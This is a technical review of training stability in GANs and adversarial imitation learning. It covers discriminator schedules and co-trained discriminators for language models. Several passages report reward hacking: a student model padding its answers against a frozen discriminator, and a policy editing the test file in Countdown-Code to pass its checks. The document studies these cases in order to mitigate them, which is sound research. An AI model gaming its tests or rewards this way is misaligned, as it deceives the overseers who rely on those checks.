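The theorem covers R1 alone, yet training with R1 alone diverged, and varying the paired loss's penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that training starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, real and generated images are far apart, and limiting the discriminator's slopes at real images does little to limit them at generated ones. In the failed runs, the slopes at generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues therefore use both penalties. Their model, which combines the new loss with a modern architecture, reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 on 256-pixel face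 images, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an older GAN. In their step-by-step comparison, the loss accounted for only a small part of the improvement, though its stability allowed them to simplify the rest of the model.

### A model with exactly solvable training

*Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) analyses a GAN simple enough to follow throughout training, including the path from a random start, which local theorems don't describe. The n-dimensional data vary mainly along a few directions, with random noise added, and a linear generator has to learn those directions. The discriminator learns its own directions and measures how much of a sample lies along them.

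Individual weights move randomly in this model because each step uses one random real sample and one generated one. But a few numbers, such as the overlap between the generator's directions and the true ones, follow a fixed set of differential equations more and more closely as n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

Let λ be the strength of the data's variation along one direction, η the noise level, τ the discriminator's learning rate and τ̃ the generator's. If the generator uses the correct strengths and noise level, it can learn the direction stably when

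τη² < λ < 2τ²η²/τ̃

Learning can't begin below this range because the signal is too weak, and the correct solution is unstable above it. A slower generator raises the upper limit, and the range exists only if the generator's learning rate is less than twice the discriminator's. With τ = 0.5, η = 1 and a value of 10.8 in the strongest direction, the theory predicts failure once τ̃ exceeds about 0.046, and simulated training failed near that value.

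This supports the idea behind two time scales without requiring the learning rates to fall to zero. In the formula, as in the Dirac-GAN, some noise is needed to damp the rotation. Without noise (η = 0), the upper limit is zero, so the correct solution is never stable. However, more noise also raises the strength a direction needs before the generator can learn it.

The generator in this model can converge to a poor result. In tests on three image datasets, Bond and Doğan gave the generator either strengths estimated from the data or random ones. With random strengths, it converged faster, but to directions further from the data's main ones. The model is linear with a single layer, so it can't show how the limits would change for deep networks.

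### Averaging over rounds

The regret approach gives up on the last iterate and asks only about the average. It applies to convex MDPs, where the goal is to minimise f(d). The game that Zahavy and colleagues derive from this problem has the payoff

L(d, λ) = λ·d − f\*(λ)

where λ now assigns a cost to each state-action pair. The policy player chooses d to lower L, and the cost player chooses λ to raise it.

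Suppose that after K rounds the policy player's average regret is at most ε and the cost player's is at most δ. Let d̄ be the average occupancy measure, and P the average payoff over the K rounds. The proof takes two steps:

- No fixed cost function would have raised the average payoff by more than δ. The highest payoff that a fixed cost function achieves against d̄ is f(d̄), so P ≥ f(d̄) − δ.
- No fixed policy would have lowered the average payoff by more than ε. Because L is concave in λ, the best fixed policy would have achieved a payoff of at most the minimum of f, so P ≤ min f + ε.

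Together these give f(d̄) ≤ min f + ε + δ. For suitable algorithms, both regrets shrink at a rate of 1/√K, so the error of the average policy does too.

The individual policies can be very poor. In the two-output example, where A makes up 70% of the data, suppose the discriminator trains on samples from all previous generators and each new generator fully optimises against it. If A has been too rare so far, the next generator produces only A, and otherwise only B. Starting with A, the first ten generators produce

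A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A

None of them resembles the data, but together they produce exactly 70% A. Fully optimising against a frozen discriminator ruins a single generator, but it is acceptable here because a best response has no regret. However, it can require many samples. When the policy player approximates its best response from samples, the bounds that Zahavy and colleagues derive grow like 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ as the target error ε shrinks, depending on the cost player.

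Averaging is awkward with neural networks because the theorem applies to the average of the policies' behaviour, not of their weights. The direct method is to store all K networks and pick one at random for each episode. One can instead compute a single policy from the average occupancy measure, by dividing the frequency of each state-action pair by the frequency of its state, but only when there are few enough states to list. One could also train a new network to imitate the mixture, but this second round of imitation would add its own errors.

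Many image GANs keep a running average of recent generator weights, which takes little compute. But the theorem doesn't cover this average, because a network's output isn't linear in its weights. For example, two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and a network with the average of their weights may compute a different function.

With a fixed reward, the usual alternative to averaging is to keep the best policy found. Agarwal and colleagues give several guarantees for that policy, and note that averaging doesn't generally produce a single good solution in non-convex problems. Keeping the best policy doesn't work in a game, because a mixture may be good even when every policy in it is bad, as with the ten generators above.

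In the Dirac-GAN, θ cycles around 0 when the networks take turns updating, so its average approaches 0, the correct value. But the mixture of all the generators produces points on both sides of 0. A linear discriminator can't distinguish this mixture from the data because both have the same mean. The mixture therefore solves the game against a linear discriminator, which may be an easier problem than matching the data.

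### Global results for adversarial imitation

Imitation learning has stronger convergence guarantees than those known for GANs in general, but only in restricted settings. In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) study the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The policy is a matrix that maps states to actions, and the discriminator learns the matrices that define the cost.

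They prove that alternating gradient steps converge to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate from any starting policy that keeps the system stable. The main danger is that an update to the cost could lead to a policy under which the state grows without limit, so they cap the cost's learning rate relative to the policy's. Heusel and colleagues restrict the ratio in the opposite direction, so there is no general rule about which player should be faster.

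The uniqueness comes from a strongly convex penalty on the cost function. This penalty usually also moves the equilibrium away from the expert's policy. If the learned policy matched the expert's exactly, the two performance terms would cancel and the penalty alone would determine the cost, but the expert's policy usually isn't optimal for that cost.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) extends global convergence results to policies and rewards that are two-layer neural networks. Training updates the policy with natural policy gradient steps and the reward with gradient steps, while a third network estimates the Q-function. After T rounds, the learned policy's distance from the expert is of order 1/√T.

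This distance is the expert's largest advantage over the policy under any reward in the allowed class. When it is small, no reward in the class favours the expert by much, but a reward outside the class still might. The class contains only reward networks whose weights stay within a fixed radius of their random starting values. Very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights within such a region, which makes the analysis possible.

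Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why starting from a cloned policy helps so little. Earlier experiments had found that such a policy quickly gets worse when adversarial training begins. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the expert's return and the learner's by three main terms, ignoring constants and logarithms:

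reward error + √(SAH²/N) + √(SAH⁴/(KN))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, N is the number of demonstrations and K is the number of rounds. The middle term doesn't depend on K, so further training can't make up for too few demonstrations. The last term already benefits from the cloned policy, but the reward error remains because the starting reward is random and may steer a good policy in the wrong direction.

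Their method, CoPT-AIL, therefore starts with the reward log π_c(a | s), where π_c is the cloned policy. Watson and colleagues keep nearly the same reward fixed, whereas CoPT-AIL replaces it during adversarial training. If the expert maximises reward plus entropy, the expert's log-probability differs from the true reward only by terms that cancel when one compares two policies. On eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks.

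The theory explains only part of this benefit. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues analyse, each later round computes the best reward from scratch, so the starting reward affects only the first policy update. With rewards between 0 and 1, its error adds at most 2H/K to the bound. With 100 state-action pairs and 10,000 demonstrations, this addition exceeds the bound's middle term for only about 20 rounds. In practice, a reward network learns gradually from its starting weights, so good pretraining may help for much longer than the theorem suggests.

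### Assumptions that practice breaks

Practical systems usually break at least one assumption of each theorem. They may still succeed, but the theorems can't explain why.

| Assumption | Results that use it | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts near the equilibrium | Mescheder and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Weights start at random or come from a different training objective |
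| The generator can match the data exactly | Mescheder and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Limited size and regularisation prevent an exact match |
| Learning rates fall towards zero at different speeds, and gradients are smooth | Heusel and colleagues | Learning rates are often constant, and ReLU networks have kinks |
| Both players have low regret, and costs are bounded | Zahavy and colleagues | Deep networks have no regret guarantee, and log D is unbounded |
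| The result is an average policy or a random choice among all rounds | Zahavy and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Users keep the latest network or average its recent weights |
| The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic | Cai and colleagues | Robots make and break contact, and text has no such structure |
| Weights stay close to a random start, and actions are finite in number | Zhang and colleagues | Weights move freely, and robot actions are often continuous |
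| States and actions are few enough to list, and Q-values are exact | Xu and colleagues | Networks estimate Q from samples |

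## What a changing reward does to reinforcement learning algorithms

A working reinforcement learning algorithm may have a critic trained on earlier rewards, a buffer of stored experience, and running averages that rescale returns. All of these depend on past rewards, so a discriminator update can make them wrong even though nothing in the environment has changed. Convergence theorems usually leave these parts out and treat the policy update as a single step.

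### Values, rewards and averages that go out of date

Suppose a policy earns 0.7 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the correct value of its state is 70. The discriminator then becomes stricter and the reward falls to 0.35. The correct value is now 35, but the critic still outputs 70. With temporal-difference learning, the critic's next target is 0.35 + 0.99 × 70 = 69.65, so even an update that moves the critic all the way to the target removes only 1% of the error. Halving the error takes 69 such updates, and the discriminator may have changed many times by then. With targets that add up ten observed rewards before using the critic's estimate, halving the error would take about seven updates.

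The discriminator lowers its ratings most for whatever the policy overproduces, so the critic overestimates those actions in particular. This uneven error can change which actions the policy favors, whereas an equal error in every action's value would not. The harm is greatest when the policy follows the critic's gradient, because it is then optimizing an outdated reward.

One could bypass the critic by differentiating the discriminator's current reward with respect to the action, but this gradient leaves out the action's later consequences. Blondé and colleagues added it to the critic's gradient whenever the two pointed in similar directions, but this almost never happened, so the addition changed nothing.

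Stored experience causes a second problem. Off-policy methods save past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so they need fewer new interactions. If the buffer also stores rewards, the policy trains on rewards from old discriminators. Blondé and colleagues store only the state, action and next state, and get the reward from the latest discriminator each time they draw a transition, which takes little extra computation.

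Blondé and colleagues' base method, SAM, trains the policy, critic and discriminator from the same buffer. Rescoring keeps its rewards current, but the critic's targets still depend on two changing quantities, the learned reward and the critic's own estimate for the next state. Blondé and colleagues divide the reward conceptually into a stationary and a non-stationary part and argue that the variance of each adds to the variance of the Q-values. Standard normalisation can reduce the effect of the stationary part, because past returns are a good guide to its scale, but it can't do this for the non-stationary part.

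They tested this by rescaling returns with running statistics, and separately with POP-ART, a method for rewards of very different sizes. Neither helped, and both significantly worsened performance on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They argue that this happens because running statistics mix in rewards from outdated discriminators, which undoes part of the benefit of rescoring, and slow the critic's response to new rewards. The result fits this explanation, but they didn't measure the two parts of the reward separately.

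### Discriminators that learn too fast or too slowly

If the discriminator learns too fast, it gives nearly the same low reward to everything the policy does, so the reward provides little information about which actions are better.

In imitation learning, such a discriminator may also reward only the exact state-action pairs in the expert's recordings. Blondé and colleagues describe how the resulting narrow peaks in the reward affect an off-policy algorithm. In a sum of observed rewards over a long episode, a single peak has little effect. Temporal-difference learning, however, reproduces the peak in the critic's value estimates, and a policy trained with the critic's gradient then overfits to it.

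If the discriminator learns too slowly, the policy can exploit outdated ratings, and this can show up in the average reward. Under −log(1 − D), a discriminator that is optimal for the current policy gives an average reward of at most log 2 ≈ 0.693, so a higher average means the discriminator is not optimal for that policy. In the two-output example, where A makes up 70% of the data, the discriminator that is optimal for q = 0.5 gives A a reward of 0.875. If the generator then switched to producing only A, its reward would average 0.875 until the next discriminator update, and 0.531 once the discriminator became optimal again.

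### The techniques known in 2016

Pfau and Vinyals listed in a table the techniques that practitioners used to stabilise GANs and actor-critic methods, and recorded whether anyone had shown that each one helped. A "no" means that no one had yet shown a benefit.

| Technique | What it does | Helped GANs | Helped actor-critic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing learning | Pauses a network that has become too strong | Yes | Yes |
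| Label smoothing | Replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values | Yes | No |
| Historical averaging | Penalises parameters for moving far from their past average | Yes | No |
| Minibatch discrimination | Lets the discriminator judge whole batches, which exposes repeated samples | Yes | No |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales a network's activations using batch statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Target networks | Compute the critic's targets with a separate, slower-changing copy | Not applicable | Yes |
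| Replay buffers | Reuse old samples | No | Yes |
| Entropy regularisation | Rewards varied actions | No | Yes |
| Compatible critics | Give the critic a form that keeps the policy gradient unbiased | No | Yes |

Adversarial imitation with a critic can use techniques from both GANs and reinforcement learning. For example, SAM uses target networks for its critic, although they don't apply to a GAN's discriminator. A technique that helps one network can harm another. Blondé and colleagues normalised the states given to the policy and critic, but found that doing the same for the discriminator mostly lowered performance.

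### Smoothing the reward

The most effective technique in Blondé and colleagues' experiments isn't in the 2016 table. They limit the discriminator's slope with a gradient penalty, which adds the following term to its loss:

λ E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

Here k is the target slope and λ is the penalty's strength. The penalty encourages a Lipschitz constraint near the samples where it applies. Such a penalty can make a GAN converge near its equilibrium, but here its main purpose is to flatten the narrow peaks that would otherwise pass into the critic.

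Blondé and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on simulated control tasks with up to ten expert demonstrations, of which they kept only every twentieth step. Without the penalty, the off-policy agent collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, another way to limit slopes, helped slightly, and adding label smoothing helped considerably more, but performance stayed far below the expert's. With the penalty, the agent came close to the expert, and label smoothing made little difference. The one exception was the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum, where the penalty mattered much less.

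In the on-policy version of Ho and Ermon's method, which learns from fresh experience, the agent reached peak performance without the penalty on all five tasks tested. It learned faster without the penalty on two tasks and faster with it on the other three. This supports the idea that sharp rewards are so damaging because of temporal-difference learning, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

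Blondé and colleagues also try to prove that a smooth reward makes the value function smooth. Suppose the reward's slope is at most δ. Let A limit how strongly the next state responds to the current state and action, and B how strongly the policy's action responds to the state. They bound the slope of Q by δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C = A² · max(1, B²). But their proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which isn't generally true. The bound fails, for example, when the state s never changes and the reward is δs. Q then has a slope of δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99, while the formula gives a bound of about 7δ.

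The ordinary triangle inequality gives a valid bound of δ/(1 − γK), where K = A√(1 + B²), when γK is less than 1. A smoother reward therefore makes the value function smoother, but the guarantee is weaker than the published one. If γK is above 1, a gentle slope in the reward can become very steep in Q over a long episode.

Blondé and colleagues also tried random expert distillation, which learns a reward from the expert data before policy training and then keeps it fixed, so it can't go out of date. The agent stopped improving well below the expert's level on every task. Once it behaved roughly like the expert, nearly all its rewards were the same, which gave it little incentive to do more than avoid falling over. However, the comparison may understate what the fixed reward can do, because they replaced the method's hand-tuned reward scales, which differ between tasks by up to four orders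 of magnitude, with automatic scaling.

### What half a million agents showed

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested whether such findings hold when other settings vary too. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, using four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. In the first experiment, they drew 57 settings at random for each of more than 120,000 agents. They then removed clearly poor options and trained at least 250,000 more agents with 43 settings. For each option they report the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what the best of 13 random configurations would achieve.

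Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. But dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often performed about as well as methods designed for adversarial training, such as the gradient penalty. Agents did very well on the easier tasks with no explicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation mattered only on Humanoid, a simulated human body, and on harder tasks.

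This conflicts with the claim that a gradient penalty is necessary. Blondé and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that dropout and weight decay also limit a network's slopes, though less directly, and they restrict their claim to their own computing budget. That doesn't explain the agents that succeeded without any regularisation. A more likely explanation is the discriminator's learning rate, which Orsini and colleagues tuned together with the regulariser because the two interacted strongly. The best rate could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A discriminator that changes this slowly is less likely to form sharp peaks, and the critic has more time to adjust.

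This is the reverse of the two-time-scale theorem for GANs, in which the discriminator learns faster. That theorem has no critic between the discriminator and the policy. With a critic, a fast discriminator may be useless even if it tracks the policy well, because the policy learns from value estimates that lag behind the discriminator.

Starting from a cloned policy helped little because the critic and discriminator were both random at first. Clipping large rewards helped mainly with one unusual reward function that contains an exponential, and brought only small gains with −log(1 − D).

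The study also shows how a flawed reward can look like successful imitation. In five of the tasks, episodes end early if the agent fails. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it favours long episodes, whereas log D is always negative and favours short ones. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added an explicit final state that the discriminator could rate, which suggests that much of the advantage had come from rewarding survival. The best reward also depended on the source of the demonstrations. The logit reward, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, and −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones.

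### Training the discriminator on old samples

Pfau and Vinyals tried a replay buffer for GANs, storing earlier images to keep the discriminator from fitting the current generator too closely, but they couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions. They give no further details, but the two-output example shows one possible cause. Suppose the generator has reached the correct value, q = 0.7, while the average over the buffer is still 0.5. A discriminator trained on the buffer rates A at 0.583 and B at 0.375, so it pushes the generator past the correct value. The push reverses only after enough new samples have entered the buffer, which takes longer with a larger buffer.

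Replay has since become standard in adversarial imitation. SAM and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* introduced it for the discriminator in 2018, and the two methods needed up to 100 times fewer interactions with the environment than Ho and Ermon's. Much of this gain comes from reusing experience to train the policy and critic. An ordinary GAN doesn't need this reuse because it can generate new samples with little computation. The replay buffer also changes more gradually than the policy, so it can slow the drift of the reward. Blondé and colleagues caution that small batches drawn from the buffer can still differ a lot from one update to the next.

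Orsini and colleagues found that never deleting anything from the policy's replay buffer worked best in most environments. Adding expert transitions to the policy's training data brought only minor gains. On Humanoid, performance fell significantly with even one expert transition for every 256 from the agent, possibly because the discriminator had memorised the expert data and rated it too highly.

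### Limiting the generator's step

If the discriminator's ratings are reliable only near the generator that it last trained on, one can also restrict how far the generator moves. PPO does this for policies through the ratio

ρ(x) = q_new(x) / q_old(x)

which is the factor by which an update changes a sample's probability. If a sample's reward is above average, raising ρ above 1 + ε brings no further gain in the objective. If its reward is below average, lowering ρ below 1 − ε brings none either.

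In the two-output example with ε = 0.2, a generator that starts at q = 0.5 and fully optimises this objective moves to 0.6 instead of 1. If the discriminator is optimal in every round, the generator then moves up to 0.72 and down to 0.576. Clipping replaces the jumps between all A and all B with a smaller oscillation around the right answer.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving GAN Training with Probability Ratio Clipping and Sample Reweighting*, applied the idea to GANs. An image generator can't compute q(x), so they train a separate classifier C to tell real images from generated ones. If C is optimal, q(x) equals p(x)(1 − C(x))/C(x), and the unknown p(x) cancels out of the ratio:

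ρ(x) = [(1 − C_new(x)) / C_new(x)] · [C_old(x) / (1 − C_old(x))]

The classifier gets only one training step after each generator update. If one step is too few, it underestimates the generator's movement and clipping starts too late. Another weakness is that Wu and colleagues multiply the ratio by the discriminator's raw score instead of its difference from the average. In a Wasserstein GAN, adding a constant to every score would change which samples the clipping affects, even though it leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged.

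Wu and colleagues combine clipping with a change to the discriminator's training, in which each generated sample is weighted in proportion to the exponential of its score, so clearly poor samples count for little. On CIFAR-10, reweighting alone gave a Fréchet inception distance of 13.21, and adding clipping lowered it to 10.70. Clipping alone brought no improvement over a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. They argue that the two parts belong together in their derivation. But the runs with clipping also used five generator updates per round instead of one, which they justify by saying that clipping makes this safe, so the gain may come partly from the extra updates.

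Their text results need more caution. On the artificial task from SeqGAN, the method scored 5.67 and real data scored 5.75 (lower is better). Caccia and colleagues showed that a generator can improve this score by concentrating on the most probable sequences, so the method probably beat real data by losing diversity.

### Updating the discriminator only when it falls behind

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* applies the old technique of freezing a network through an automatic rule. The policy is a small transformer that plays chords to a live melody without access to future notes. Earlier reinforcement learning for this task used fixed reward models that score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained this way learned to repeat a few safe chords, which fit well but are monotonous. The paper's method, GAPT, adds a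 discriminator that compares whole chord sequences with real ones. The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the fixed models' coherence score, rule-based penalties and the discriminator reward −log(1 − D).

Training has two phases:

- During the first 200 PPO updates, the discriminator gets one update for every five policy updates.
- During the remaining 800, it updates only when the discriminator reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. Otherwise it stays frozen.

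The threshold is well above 0.693, the highest average an optimal discriminator could give, so the gate opens only when the discriminator is clearly out of date. It opened 27 times, bringing the total to 67 discriminator updates. The reward was therefore fixed for most of training. The critic seems to have adjusted to the changes in reward, since its estimates differed from those in a run without the discriminator by roughly the size of the discriminator reward.

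The researchers measured harmony as the share of melody time in which the note belongs to the current chord. Their diversity score estimates how many distinct patterns appear across all the chord sequences.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier reinforcement learning system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
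| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and the difference in diversity held across three random seeds. The run without it still had an entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from a reference model, but these did not prevent the collapse. Both were weak, with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.001. The discriminator had a similar effect with GRPO in place of PPO, raising test-set diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

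In other ablations, doubling the weight of the discriminator reward lowered harmony to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity. A discriminator that also received the melody worked less well, with a diversity of 23.5, perhaps because it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords.

When the researchers removed the rule-based penalties, the policy produced invalid chord sequences, even though a discriminator should identify these easily. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences brought back reasonable results. The gate might have contributed to the failure. It unfreezes the discriminator only when the discriminator reward is high, so if the policy loses discriminator reward but gains more from the coherence score, the discriminator stays frozen and never trains on the new behaviour. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

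Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. GAPT had the highest average ratings for how well its chords fit, how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving "the same two chords". But the musicians didn't play with the version of GAPT without the discriminator, and ReaLchords also had less varied training data and no entropy bonus. The ratings are therefore better evidence for the whole system than for the discriminator.

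No experiment compared the gate with a fixed schedule or with constant updates. The results are good evidence for adding a discriminator in this task, but they don't show that the gating rule made training stable.

### Stabilising a discriminator of reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worry more about a discriminator that learns too slowly. They train language models on worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions. After 250 warm-up steps, they update the discriminator three times for every policy update. It trains on a buffer of the 50 most recent batches, which widens its training data and makes the reward drift less. The policy's reward for each token is the discriminator's logit, clipped so that a few extreme values can't dominate an update.

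The ratio of discriminator training to policy training varies across these studies. In GAPT, the discriminator's peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's, but the discriminator took about one gradient step for every 15 of the policy's. Fanconi and colleagues started the discriminator's learning rate at twice the policy's and updated the discriminator more often, while Orsini and colleagues got their best results with far lower discriminator learning rates. How fast the reward changes also depends on the size of the networks, their starting points and the number of updates, so a ratio that works in one system is weak evidence for what will work in another.

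Clipping is the only one of the three stabilisers that Fanconi and colleagues tested separately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small model answered 52% to 58% of the problems correctly across six clipping ranges. It reached 58% with no clipping, so they call clipping a secondary choice.

Performance depended much more on how often the discriminator's score entered the reward. A sparse version scored only the end of a solution, an intermediate version scored every 15th token, and a dense version scored every token. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, the sparse version reached 85.8%, the intermediate version 78.8% and the dense version 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for supervised training on the same solutions. The sparse version beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though some margins were small compared with the uncertainty.

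Separate rewards for each token should make credit assignment easier, but this algorithm averages them and gives every token in a solution the same advantage. The discriminator's errors on every token therefore affected the policy, but the policy did not learn which tokens deserved credit.

The discriminator's training examples also had a large effect. A discriminator trained only to separate expert solutions from the model's can rely on differences in style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count the model's own solutions as positive examples when their answers match the expert's, and add corrupted expert solutions as negative ones. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, counting matching solutions as positive raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding corrupted solutions made the discriminator better at recognising correct solutions but hardly changed the policy's accuracy.

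A discriminator can contain useful information even when training on it goes badly. The dense version that reached 38.4% rose to 55.7% when its discriminator chose the best of 16 sampled solutions. Choosing this way doesn't give the policy repeated chances to exploit the discriminator's errors.

During training, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy on held-out questions didn't. The discriminator's accuracy can be just as misleading, because a fall towards 50% may mean either that the policy has become as good as the expert or that the discriminator can no longer recognise good reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues therefore treat the fall as progress only if accuracy on held-out questions also rises.

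## Frozen and co-trained discriminators compared

Updating the discriminator makes the reward harder to optimise, but it may also make it harder to exploit. Against a frozen discriminator, a generator can drift towards outputs that get undeservedly high ratings, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's tests on image GANs. This is a form of reward hacking. Co-training soon adds such outputs to the discriminator's examples of generated samples, so the discriminator can learn to rate them lower.

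Four recent methods apply this idea to language models. Their results mostly favour co-training, but only one compares frozen and updated discriminators of the same kind.

### The same discriminator, frozen or updated

GAD, the method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat, whose token probabilities are secret. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score D, which can be any number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt by minimising

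−log σ(D(y_t) − D(y_s))

where y_t is the teacher's answer, y_s is the student's and σ is the logistic function. The student's reward is D(y_s), and it trains with GRPO on groups of eight answers. If p and q are the teacher's and student's distributions over answers, the optimal score is log p(y) − log q(y) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the student in effect receives the logit of an ordinary discriminator.

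For the frozen version, the researchers gave the student one epoch of supervised training on the teacher's answers. They then paused the student, trained the discriminator on the student's answers for two epochs, and used the trained discriminator as a fixed reward. In the co-trained version, the student and discriminator warmed up together for one epoch and then trained against each other for two.

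The student trained against the frozen discriminator began to hack the reward after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, the student's answers did not grow like this in a run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up. Students with only supervised training write answers about as long as the teacher's, so the frozen discriminator was probably trained on few very long student answers and did not learn to rate them low.

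This comparison is the best controlled because both discriminators have the same design, task and source of data. Co-training didn't entirely remove the drift in length. The GAD students averaged 372 to 439 tokens on the main test set, more than both the teacher and the same models before training. The researchers also chose checkpoints to report partly by whether the answers had an acceptable length, which could hide further drift.

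Updating the discriminator wasn't sufficient by itself. The researchers removed each half of the warm-up for a student with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score the answers:

| Training | Main test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

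The discriminator gave so little useful feedback without its own warm-up that the student ended up slightly worse than with supervised training alone. Without the student's warm-up, the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily at first. Xu and colleagues similarly found that in imitation learning, pretraining the policy helped little unless they also pretrained the reward.

Co-training also doesn't guarantee variety. In a toy test with a student too simple to match its teacher, GAD concentrated probability on the outputs the student could reproduce, whereas supervised training spread it over all the teacher's outputs. This is expected from the logit reward, which corresponds to minimising KL(q‖p).

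### Adding a discriminator to a flawed checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, to score outputs. The checker doesn't change, so a model can keep exploiting any flaw in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the checker's score of 0 or 1 by D, the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. Their method, VARL, trains the discriminator on demonstrations and on those of the model's answers that pass the checker. If the discriminator is optimal, the expected reward is

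pass rate × [1/2 − ¼ Σ (p(z) − q(z))² / (p(z) + q(z))]

where z stands for the features of an answer that the discriminator sees, p is their distribution in the demonstrations and q is their distribution in the model's passing answers. The reward is highest when every answer passes and the passing answers match the demonstrations. With the logit in place of D, the second factor would be negative whenever p and q differ, so passing more often could lower the reward.

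The main test of reward hacking was Countdown-Code. The model must combine three or four integers to reach a target and write the solution in one file, but it can also edit the file that contains the test. The hacking rate is the model's score on the test it submitted minus its score on the original test. Damani and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, then applied RLVR with a penalty for departing from that model. They tried three penalty strengths, including zero, and the hacking rate stayed above 96% with each. With VARL it was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

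They argue that the penalty failed because it compares models token by token, and a hacked answer can reuse most of the original model's tokens and patterns. A discriminator that evaluates the whole answer can detect that the test file has changed. Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to near zero, perhaps because by then hacked answers had become common enough for the discriminator to associate them with the model.

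The low final rate is surprising because 10% of the demonstrations also contained hacking. Let h be the share of hacks among the model's passing answers. An optimal discriminator that could only tell whether an answer was hacked would rate a hacked answer at 0.1/(0.1 + h) and an honest one at 0.9/(1.9 − h). At h = 0.5 these ratings are 0.17 and 0.64, so the honest answer is rated higher. At h = 0.05 they are 0.67 and 0.49, so the hacked answer is rated higher. Matching these demonstrations perfectly would therefore mean hacking in 10% of passing answers. The final rate may be lower because VARL's discriminator also trains on stored samples, which would include hacks from the earlier spike. The result doesn't show that a co-trained discriminator removes faults that the demonstrations share.

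The experiment also doesn't compare frozen and co-trained discriminators, because the RLVR baselines had no discriminator. An edited test file is easy to spot, so a frozen discriminator that had seen a few hacks might have worked too.

Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment comes closer to comparing frozen and co-trained discriminators, because its "checker" was a frozen language model. This judge compared each generated story with a human one, and the generator was rewarded for winning. After training on this reward alone, more than half of the generated stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% of the generated stories were overwritten. VARL multiplied the same judge's reward by the co-trained discriminator's rating. Its stories stayed much closer to the human mix of styles, while their win rate against human stories, according to a different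 judge, rose from 2% to 22%. RLVR's win rate was only slightly higher. In the music accompaniment experiment, too, adding a discriminator to fixed rewards restored most of the lost diversity.

*RAPID³* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combination in image generation. It trains small policies to decide which computations an image generator can skip. A co-trained discriminator raises the reward for images that resemble the full generator's output, so that the policies aren't rewarded for speed or a quality score alone.

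### A frozen judge of scientific abstracts

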